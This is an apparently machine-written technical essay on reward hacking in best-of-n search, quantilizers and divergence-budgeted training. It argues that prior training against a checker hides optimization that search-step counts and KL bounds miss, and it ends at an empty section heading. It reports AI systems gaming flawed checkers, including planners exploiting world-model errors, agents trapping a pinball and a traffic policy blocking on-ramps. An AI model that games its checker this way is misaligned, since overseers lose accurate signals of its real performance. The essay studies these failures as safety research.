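# Hidden optimization in proposal generators and the limits of counting search steps

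## Generators, checkers and search budgets

In many AI systems, a *generator*, often a language model, proposes candidates, such as plans for a robot, programs, proofs, or replies to a question. A *checker* scores them, and the system acts on the candidate with the highest score. The checker can be a simulator that predicts what a plan would do, a test suite that runs a program, or a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Most checkers make mistakes, and a system that searches hard enough tends to find them. Some AI safety proposals therefore limit the search with a *search budget*, stated as a number of candidates or as a distance from where the search began. How much protection this gives depends on the generator, especially on whether someone had already optimized it against the same checker before the count began.

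The *true objective* is what the designers want, but they can rarely compute it, so they need a checker. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and the checker's score as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. They call the difference the proxy gap. A gap that was the same for every candidate would do no harm, because it would not change the ranking. The harm comes from *exploits*, which are candidates that the checker rates highly although they fail the true objective.

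The simplest search is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from the generator, scores them all and keeps the top one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computing on a question. Best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged. The *base distribution* is the mix of candidates before any selection, and a search budget is measured relative to it.

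For budgets stated as a distance, the usual measure is the *KL divergence*. If $Q$ is the base distribution and $P$ the distribution after selection, then

$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as selection makes common what used to be rare. Say that 1% of a planner's candidates are risky shortcuts and 99% are ordinary routes, and that after selection half of the executed plans are shortcuts. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.99)$, or about 1.6 nats. The same figure would come out if the shortcuts were excellent, so the divergence measures how far the system's choices have moved and leaves open whether they got better.

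### A planner and a flawed simulator

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) followed a search step by step as it went wrong. In one task, Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The checker is DINO-WM, a world model, meaning a neural network that predicts, in compressed form, what the camera will show after a given series of actions. A plan scores better the closer its predicted view is to a picture of the goal. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

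Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round to check its actual result. The predicted cost kept falling, but the success rate on the 148 problems peaked at 56% after round 11 and dropped to 39% by the final round, round 30. Of the 122 problems solved in at least one round, the final plan failed on 64. When they extended the search to round 60, the success rate fell to 28%. In one illustrated example, the world model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

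The error arose because some position labels in the world model's training data disagreed with the images, and the search found plans that exploited the disagreement. The world model's own output gave almost no warning, because its predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. Among thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier point, and the other six lost at most 8%.

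### Why harder selection finds more errors

Suppose that 1 in 200 of a planner's candidates drives through a wall that the simulator has in the wrong place, and that the simulator scores each of these above every plan that works. With the generator and simulator unchanged, the chance that at least one such candidate turns up and wins rises from about 5% with ten draws to 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

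Most real errors are matters of degree. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) write a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error, and consider a planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of N. This favours plans with low real costs, but it equally favours plans whose errors make their predicted costs too low. If the candidates differ little in real cost and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds its predicted cost by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The gap grows slowly with N, from roughly $3.0\sigma$ for 100 candidates to $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000.

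So a large search over mild errors may do little damage, and the outcome turns on how the extreme scores behave. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all Gaussian. If correct answers score better on average but wrong ones vary more, a few extra draws help and many extra draws hurt. The wrong answers catch up at around

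$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

which is a rough crossover scale rather than the exact best n. It is very sensitive to its inputs. With a difference of 0.5 between the standard deviations, a gap of 1 between the means puts the crossover near 7 draws, and a gap of 2 puts it near 3,000. A developer who misjudges the checker's quality somewhat could misjudge the safe number of draws by a factor of hundreds.

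Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the effect by deliberately corrupting a simulator. At each decision, they sampled up to 75 candidate actions from a robot-control model and used the simulator to pick one. In one test, they added noise to the predicted positions of objects and allowed only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions at which the chosen action actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, and no filter based on the simulator's predictions could have caught these violations.

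Even so, more search helped on average. Over all 60 task cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the corrupted simulators, compared with 49.8% with a perfect one. The sharp reversals occurred in particular tasks, which Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed the effect strongly. In a soda handover, for example, completion fell from 50% to 10% between 5 and 75 candidates. These tasks were tested with ten episodes per setting.

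Jia and colleagues likewise found settings where the planner searched too little. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block into place, the planner failed 20 of 64 development problems. In 17 of those 20, the world model ranked a known working solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner had apparently never tried a good enough plan. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the world model never ranked the known solution first. Jia and colleagues group Wall with PushT. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict, because the groups measure different things. A planner can settle on a plan that the model overrates without having tried a working plan that has an even better score.

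Fixing the checker instead of restricting the search helps up to a point. Wall success reached 82% with a model fine-tuned on corrected labels. But a general cure looks out of reach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for acting) in the opposite of their true order. The paper's main theorem shows that, for large, continuous sets of policies, such a pair exists unless the model's ranking exactly matches the true ranking or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equally good. The theorem shows only that the pair exists, and a given search may never come near it. So even if the checker has to contain errors, a search budget can be used to make hitting them unlikely.

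An early proposal of this sort came from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, as ranked by the checker, instead of taking the single best candidate as a maximizer would. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will very probably get a good one, even though they can't vouch for any particular apple.

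### Where the limits matter

The stakes are highest when a system verifies plans against a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. Its definition requires the model to cover every potential future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If a real model falls short of this, a plan can have a valid proof and still cause harm, and a strong search over provable plans may find such a plan.

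Reward models can make quite silly errors. Lambert mentions language models that learned to repeat rare tokens because an artifact of the reward model's training gave those tokens a high score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the cap a precise meaning. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last case, the peak is the *hacking threshold*, and the sensible n is the one at that threshold, because stronger selection distorts the output without improving its quality. Yano and colleagues propose estimating a similar stopping point from the scores alone, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to them and assuming that the higher-scoring curve contains the correct answers.

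Test suites for code work a little differently, since they accept or reject. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled programs from the language models of the time until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the passing programs through a much fuller set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Bayes' theorem, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies to this situation, gives a reason. If a model solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction $\epsilon$ of bad solutions, the share of accepted solutions that are bad is

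$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon$ = 1%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 1% on a problem that the model solves half the time, and about half on a problem that it solves once in a hundred tries. Most extra attempts go to the harder problems. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each bad program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Proof checkers are an exception. They accept no invalid proofs, so there is little reason to limit the number of attempts to avoid errors, provided that the formal statement matches what people meant.

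### Ten draws from two generators

All these limits count from the base distribution, so the same count can carry different risks for different base distributions. The earlier planner drives through the misplaced wall once in 200 candidates, so ten draws carried a 5% risk. Suppose a developer has trained a second planner for months with the same simulator's score as the reward, and it proposes the wall plan one time in five. Ten draws from this planner carry an 89% risk. The untrained planner would need about 445 draws to reach that risk, but the search log shows ten draws for both planners.

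Training does not always end this way. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when the share of hacks started at 0.5, acceptance by the checker rose and correctness fell throughout the run. When the share started at 0.1, both rose. An outsider who sees only the number of draws can't tell which kind of generator produced them.

The Wall planner has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its last round draws 300 candidates, but 29 earlier rounds have already shifted the distribution toward candidates that the checker scores highly. The full search scored 9,000 candidates, so counting only the last round would miss nearly all of it. Likewise, a random pick from the apple heap is safe only if nobody has already added apples that look good but are rotten inside. MIRI cautioned in 2015 that quantilization depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution. Distance budgets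 have the same problem, because the reference model from which developers measure KL divergence can, as Lambert points out, be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning process.

Hidden optimization can enter a generator in several ways. Developers may train it by reinforcement learning on the checker's scores. They may fine-tune it on the results of best-of-n sampling, in which they generate many answers and keep those the checker rates best. They may adjust prompts, settings and training data by hand and keep the changes that raise the scores. The pretraining data may also describe the checker's weaknesses or contain solutions that people wrote to get past it.

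## What the bounds on limited search promise, and the assumption they rest on

Search budgets come with mathematical guarantees, most of which can be proved in a few lines. Each guarantee starts from a number that describes the base distribution, and earlier training can change that number.

### How far best-of-n can raise a rare candidate

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one draw from the base scores at most $s$. The best of $n$ draws scores at most $s$ exactly when all $n$ do, which has probability $F(s)^n$ because the draws are independent. If only 1% of single draws beat a given score, all 100 draws in a best-of-100 search fail to beat it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the winner beats it about 63% of the time.

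To find the chance that one particular candidate $y$ wins, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, subtract one such power from another:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, and no two candidates have the same score. The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is therefore the base probability of $y$. For any two numbers $a \ge b$ between 0 and 1, $a^n - b^n$ equals $(a-b)$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. Taking $a = F(y)$ and $b = F^-(y)$, we see that best-of-n makes no candidate more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base.

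A shorter argument covers ties and whole groups of candidates. The winner can be an exploit only if at least one of the n draws is an exploit, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. This bound does not depend on the score, so it holds for any rule that returns one of the n draws. One such rule is soft best-of-n, which picks among the draws at random with a preference for high scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this softening reduces over-optimization, especially when the checker is poor.

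Now suppose that a planner's untrained base proposes a certain exploit once in 1,000,000 draws, and that the checker ranks it above everything else. Best-of-100 picks the exploit whenever it turns up, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100} \approx 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 time in 10,000. The ceiling of n times the base probability is almost exact here. An even chance of picking the exploit would take about 693,000 draws. The bound applies to each search separately, though, and a company that runs 1,000 such searches a day should still expect an exploit about every ten days.

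### From a count to a divergence

If no candidate becomes more than n times likelier, the logarithm in the KL divergence never exceeds $\log n$, so the divergence doesn't either. A slightly finer calculation uses the winner's percentile $u$ in the base's ranking. A single draw has a uniformly distributed percentile, while the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between these two distributions is

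$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Going from percentiles back to candidates can only lose information, and losing information never increases a KL divergence. So the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base distribution is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. That is 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, and their counterexample is tiny. Let a model output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the checker prefer 1. Best-of-n then outputs 1 with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and its divergence from the base is

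$$\log 2 - h(2^{-n})$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with the given probability. This never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

The gap depends on how spread out the base distribution is. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For long replies, $\delta$ is usually very small. If it is 1 in 1,000,000 and $n$ is 100 draws, the error is at most 0.02 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to infinite sets of outputs and proved that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and identify each output.

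If the base generator already gives the checker's top-ranked candidate a probability $\varepsilon$, best-of-n can add at most $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ nats of divergence, however many draws it takes. When that candidate is an exploit that makes up half of the generator's proposals, the limit is 0.69 nats, even though a search with many draws is almost certain to select it. A low divergence can therefore mean either that the search was mild or that the generator already favoured the checker's top choice.

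There is also a loss in replacing the count with the divergence, because the divergence is an average and can hide a large change in one rare event. Raising an event's probability from $p$ to $s$ costs at least

$$s \log\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

nats, and a system that changes nothing else pays only that. For the exploit with $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000, choosing it 30% of the time costs 3.5 nats. Best-of-100 has a divergence of up to 3.6 nats and picks the exploit once in 10,000 searches. A developer who allows any search within 3.6 nats has therefore also allowed one that picks it three times in ten.

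### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer sets the ceiling directly. The actions in the top fraction $q$ of the base become $1/q$ times likelier, apart from a possible partial share at the cutoff, and the others disappear. Suppose now that each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)$, meaning some harm that the score leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. If an action from the base $D$ has an average hidden cost of $k$, then for the quantilizer's distribution $Q$

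$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, as MIRI notes, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. By the same reasoning, the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is at most $nk$. In the running example, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 picks the exploit with probability $10^{-6}/0.01$, again 1 in 10,000.

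Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off between score and guaranteed cost if the designers know only the hidden cost's average under the base. Suppose a strategy picks an action $a^*$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does. For all the designers know, $a^*$ might be the only action with a hidden cost, and then the strategy's expected cost would exceed $k/q$. To guarantee $k/q$, a strategy therefore can't pick any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does. The highest-scoring strategy within that limit gives each action as much probability as the limit allows, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probability runs out. This is what a quantilizer does.

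Best-of-100 has the same ceiling as a top-1% quantilizer, but its winner averages the 99.0th percentile of the base, against the 99.5th for the quantilizer. The difference is small, and best-of-n is more practical because it needs only n samples and no estimate of where the top 1% begins.

Both ceilings apply to a single choice, and they multiply over a series of choices. If a system picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, each step at most doubles the probability of an option, but a particular sequence of 20 options can become $2^{20}$ (about a million) times likelier. An exploit that needs 20 specific moves in a row could go from 1 in 1,000,000 to near certainty. MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Ranking complete 20-step plans and picking once would restore the ceiling of $1/q$, but the system would then have to generate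 and score whole plans.

### Adequate demonstrations

The guarantee of $k/q$ is useful only if $k$ is small. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as an explicit condition. The base is a set of human demonstrations, and the true objective is the sum of the written score $U$ and an unwritten remainder $I$, which covers whatever the designers forgot to include. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if $I$ averages at least $-k$ over them. The written score can therefore leave things out, as long as the demonstrators do those things tolerably well.

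If the remainder can only lower the result, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

A smaller $q$ raises the average score but also raises the penalty $k/q$, so the best $q$ depends on how quickly the score improves toward the top of the ranking. If the score hardly varies, plain imitation of the demonstrations is better.

The guarantee gets weaker once the remainder can also be positive. Suppose hidden benefits of 1,000 and hidden harms of 1,000 are equally common among the demonstrations. The average is zero, so the demonstrations are adequate with $k = 0$. But a quantilizer may keep only the harmful half, which makes its average remainder −1,000. Carey shows that a known upper limit on the benefits still allows a weaker guarantee. With no limit on benefits or harms, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits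 don't, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between. I think the unlimited case is the realistic one for an AI system with wide influence, since its ordinary actions can have large side effects in both directions.

Carey tested the method on three tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In Mountain Car, the goal is to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible, but the score rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, the goal is to keep a simulated one-legged robot hopping forward, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, while the true objective is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. For each quantilizer,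 Carey trained a neural network to imitate the top-scoring fraction of these attempts.

Agents trained to maximize the flawed score did badly on all three tasks. In Mountain Car the agent parked on the right-hand hill, in Hopper it leaned forward until it fell over, and in Video Pinball it trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat these maximizers every time, but only the top-1% quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines is overstated.

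The theory gives a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, because the hidden remainder there can never be positive. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. The experiments support the claim that staying near decent demonstrations prevents the worst gaming, but they only weakly support the claim that quantilizing improves on the demonstrations.

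### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits

A q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that may output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. For $q$ = 0.01 that is 6.6 bits, and for $q$ = 1 in 1,000,000 it is 20 bits.

If the optimizer has a numbered list of random draws from the base, an entry from the top fraction $q$ typically appears within the first $1/q$ entries or so. Writing down its number takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so an optimizer with a few more bits than that can match the quantilizer. Conversely, an optimizer with $b$ bits can name at most $2^b$ strategies. If the base gives each of these a probability of roughly $2^{-b}$, the top $2^{-b}$ of the ranking is filled by the best of them or by something better, so a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-b}$ does at least as well. This half of the argument works for a base that favours strategies with short descriptions, such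 as randomly chosen programs. It can fail for a base of human actions, which may never include some strategy that is easy to describe.

The equivalence can serve as an objection to quantilizers, because restricting an AI system's output is an old idea and a very capable optimizer might do damage with a few well-chosen bits. How much damage those bits can do depends on the list they select from. Seven bits can pick one of 128 entries. If the entries are ordinary human plans, the worst possible result is the worst of those 128 plans. If they come from a generator that has learned to produce exploits, seven bits are more than enough to pick an exploit.

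### Divergence budgets and the tails of the score

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually can't cap the likelihood of each output, so they penalize the KL divergence instead. The standard bound on what a given divergence can buy starts from an inequality that holds for any score $r$, any distributions $P$ and $Q$, and any positive number $t$:

$$t\left(\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r]\right) \le D_{KL}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{t(r - \mathbb{E}_Q[r])}\right]$$

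If the score under the base $Q$ has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

Quadrupling the divergence doubles the maximum gain. For best-of-100, the maximum is $2.7\sigma$, and the actual gain for a Gaussian score is $2.5\sigma$. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this maximum, because it depends only on the score's distribution under the base. The same inequality applies to the checker's error if that error has light tails under the base, so limiting the divergence also limits how much of the gain can be error.

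Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact expression. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the divergence, the best possible policy multiplies each candidate's base probability by a weight

$$w(y) = \frac{e^{\tilde{r}(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{\tilde{r}/\beta}\right]}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the checker's score. The resulting change in the true objective $r^*$ equals the covariance of $r^*$ and $w$ under the base. Optimizing against the checker thus helps only if the candidates that gain the most weight tend to be the better ones, and a single exploit can reverse this. In the running example, suppose that all other plans score about the same. The exploit then takes up half of the optimized distribution once its score exceeds theirs by $13.8\beta$, because $e^{13.8}$ is about a million. Had the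 base proposed it once in 100 draws, a lead of $4.6\beta$ would have been enough.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared practical methods with the theoretical optimum on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the highest possible score at each divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. Two methods with the same divergence can therefore reach quite different scores.

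The argument so far requires the distribution of scores to have light tails. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function decays. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. The paper calls this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

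Suppose that the score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that 1 in 1,000,000 draws scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of these draws to 1 in 100 adds more than 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.08 nats. Favoring more extreme scores requires even less divergence. Scores above 1,000,000 occur once in $10^{12}$ draws, and raising their share to 1 in 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme scores come from the checker's errors, the true objective hardly improves, since the policy behaves like the base nearly all the time.

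Kwa and colleagues showed that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the true objective grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They admit that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. They also studied the effect of keeping only candidates above a score threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the average true quality of the kept candidates falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises, so the quantilizer loses its benefit even though its bound on expected harm still holds.

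Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian, although one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that a generator using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two reward models with that chat model as the generator. But the divergence is large only because the chat model almost never writes such a string, and it would be far smaller if the starting generator had already learned to write it.

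A developer can also replace the limit on KL divergence with a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalizes making rare events common more heavily than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that such a limit rules out unlimited score inflation for a broad class of heavy tails. The ceilings on best-of-n and quantilizers are the strictest limits of this kind. They hold however heavy the tails are because they restrict how much more likely any candidate can become.

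### Checkers that agree with the true objective on the base

The bounds above limit how far a search can move, but a designer also wants to know whether the move is an improvement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the observation that people choose a checker because it works on the behaviour they have in mind. They call a checker *r-correlated* if its score has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for the checker achieves less true reward than the base policy.

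One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow among human drivers. With typical human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable score. A policy optimized for speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps permanently stuck.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement. In units of standard deviations under the base, the checker's score is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A search can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of distance from the base, one that grows quickly when rare events become common. Therefore

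$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{score gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For best-of-n, Mroueh gives an upper bound of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ on the $\chi^2$ divergence. Combining this bound with the theorem shows how many draws can be made before the guaranteed gain disappears. For a Gaussian score with a correlation of 0.9, which is a rather good checker, best-of-10 raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.7. The guaranteed gain drops to zero somewhere between 50 and 60 draws. More draws may still help, but the correlation alone no longer proves that they do.

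Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this theorem in five environments. Without a penalty, training on the flawed score led to reward hacking in all five. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the score put too much emphasis on the price of insulin, the true reward fell from −72.6 (in thousands) for the base policy to −599. A penalty on the KL divergence between the policies' actions brought it back to −73.4, about the level of the base. A $\chi^2$ penalty on how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action did better, at −47.6. Small changes in the dose can add up to very different blood sugar levels, which a penalty on individual actions misses. For language models that give a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing how often situations and actions occur, and the $\chi^2$ penalty was only slightly ahead of KL, at 16.9 against 16.8, with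 the base at 16.4. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which would be harder to identify without access to the true reward.

The base also limits how much good a search can do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect reward model, the performance any selection method can guarantee depends on the base's coverage, which is how much probability the base already gives to a better policy's answers. Developers therefore have an incentive to start from a stronger generator, and training against the checker is an obvious way to get one.

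### The premise that training on the checker removes

Each guarantee combines a limit on the search with a number that somebody has to know about the base.

| Limit on the search | Guarantee | Number taken from the base |
|---|---|---|
| n draws | chance of an exploit at most $np$ | chance $p$ of an exploit in one draw |
| Top fraction q | hidden cost at most $k/q$ | average hidden cost $k$ |
| KL divergence $D$, light tails | error grows by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ | spread $\sigma$ of the error |
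| $\chi^2$ divergence, correlated checker | lower bound on the true gain | correlation $r$ with the true reward |

The safety argument for best-of-100 in the running example combines a theorem with a measurement. By the theorem, selection multiplies the exploit's probability by at most 100 for any generator. The untrained base was measured to produce the exploit once in 1,000,000 draws, so the exploit wins with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose developers then train the generator on the checker's scores until it proposes the exploit once in 100 draws. The theorem still holds, but the bound becomes $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which rules nothing out, and the actual chance that the exploit wins is 63%. The safety argument fails because it assumes that the exploit is rare in the distribution from which the search draws, and this is no longer true after training.

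The quantilizer's bound fails in the same way, because training on the checker can raise the average hidden cost $k$. For correlated checkers, Laidlaw and colleagues observed the problem directly. They plotted the checker's score against the true reward before and after optimization, and the correlation under the base policy broke down under the optimized one. If developers then used the optimized policy as the base for a further search, the theorem's condition might no longer hold. Their definition of reward hacking would also miss some cases, since a policy would count as hacking only if it did worse than a base that was already hacking.

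For divergence budgets, the failure can even look like an improvement. Suppose training has made nearly all of a generator's proposals exploits with similar errors. The spread $\sigma$ is then small, so the bound correctly implies that further selection will add little error. But the bound doesn't include the error already present in the generator's average proposal.

Measuring the exploit's probability again after training would repair the argument, but estimating the probability of a rare event takes many samples. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000, a developer needs about 3 million draws with no exploits. Somebody also has to recognize any exploit that appears, and the checker can't, because it gives the exploit the highest score.

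## Reinforcement learning as best-of-n stored in the weights

Training that raises an exploit's frequency from 1 in 1,000,000 proposals to 1 in 100 has already searched against the checker. One can often express that search as a number of draws from the untrained base model, the same unit as a best-of-n budget, and combine it with that budget. The combined number can be thousands of times larger than the number of draws in the search log.

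### Searching now and searching in advance

A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move does *direct optimization*. It computes an answer for the current position, and limiting the number of continuations limits the whole search. A neural network that has learned from millions of games and immediately outputs a good move does *amortized optimization*. Most of the computation happened during training and the network's weights store the result, so each later move takes little computation. Many strong systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, for example, a trained network suggested moves and a tree search examined them.

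Someone with a language model and a reward model can draw 100 answers to every question and keep the one with the highest reward, or train the language model by reinforcement learning until its first answer scores about as well. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as amortized search, meaning that developers do the search once, during training, and then need less of it for each new question. They can also combine the two methods, in which case the 100 answers come from a distribution that training has already shifted toward higher rewards.

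### Best-of-n as the optimum of a training objective

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $P$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde{r}(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(P \| Q)$$

The solution $P^*$ is the previous section's exponential reweighting of the base, with $P^*(y)$ proportional to $Q(y)\, e^{\tilde{r}(y)/\beta}$. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta D_{KL}(P \| P^*)$, so it is maximized when $P = P^*$, where the divergence reaches its minimum of zero.

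Best-of-N solves the same problem for a particular choice of score. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, proved this while developing a training method whose name stands for best-of-N distillation. Let $F(y)$ again be the share of base draws that score no higher than $y$. With continuous scores, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of $y$ by $N F(y)^{N-1}$, because any of the N draws can be $y$ and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This factor is

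$$N F(y)^{N-1} = N e^{(N-1)\log F(y)}$$

which has the same form as the optimum above, with $\log F(y)$ as the score and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing the strength of the penalty. Best-of-10 corresponds to $\beta = 1/9$. It makes the top candidate 10 times likelier and a median candidate about 50 times rarer. If the same candidate can turn up more than once among the draws, a correction between 1 and N replaces the constant factor N, but the equivalence still holds.

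Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this log-quantile score is more robust to reward hacking than the raw score, partly because it depends only on how candidates rank. Ranking removes the danger from a single extreme score, since one round of best-of-10 makes an exploit at most 10 times as likely, however high it scores. But that limit applies to a single round, and training usually has more than one.

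### Rounds of training multiply

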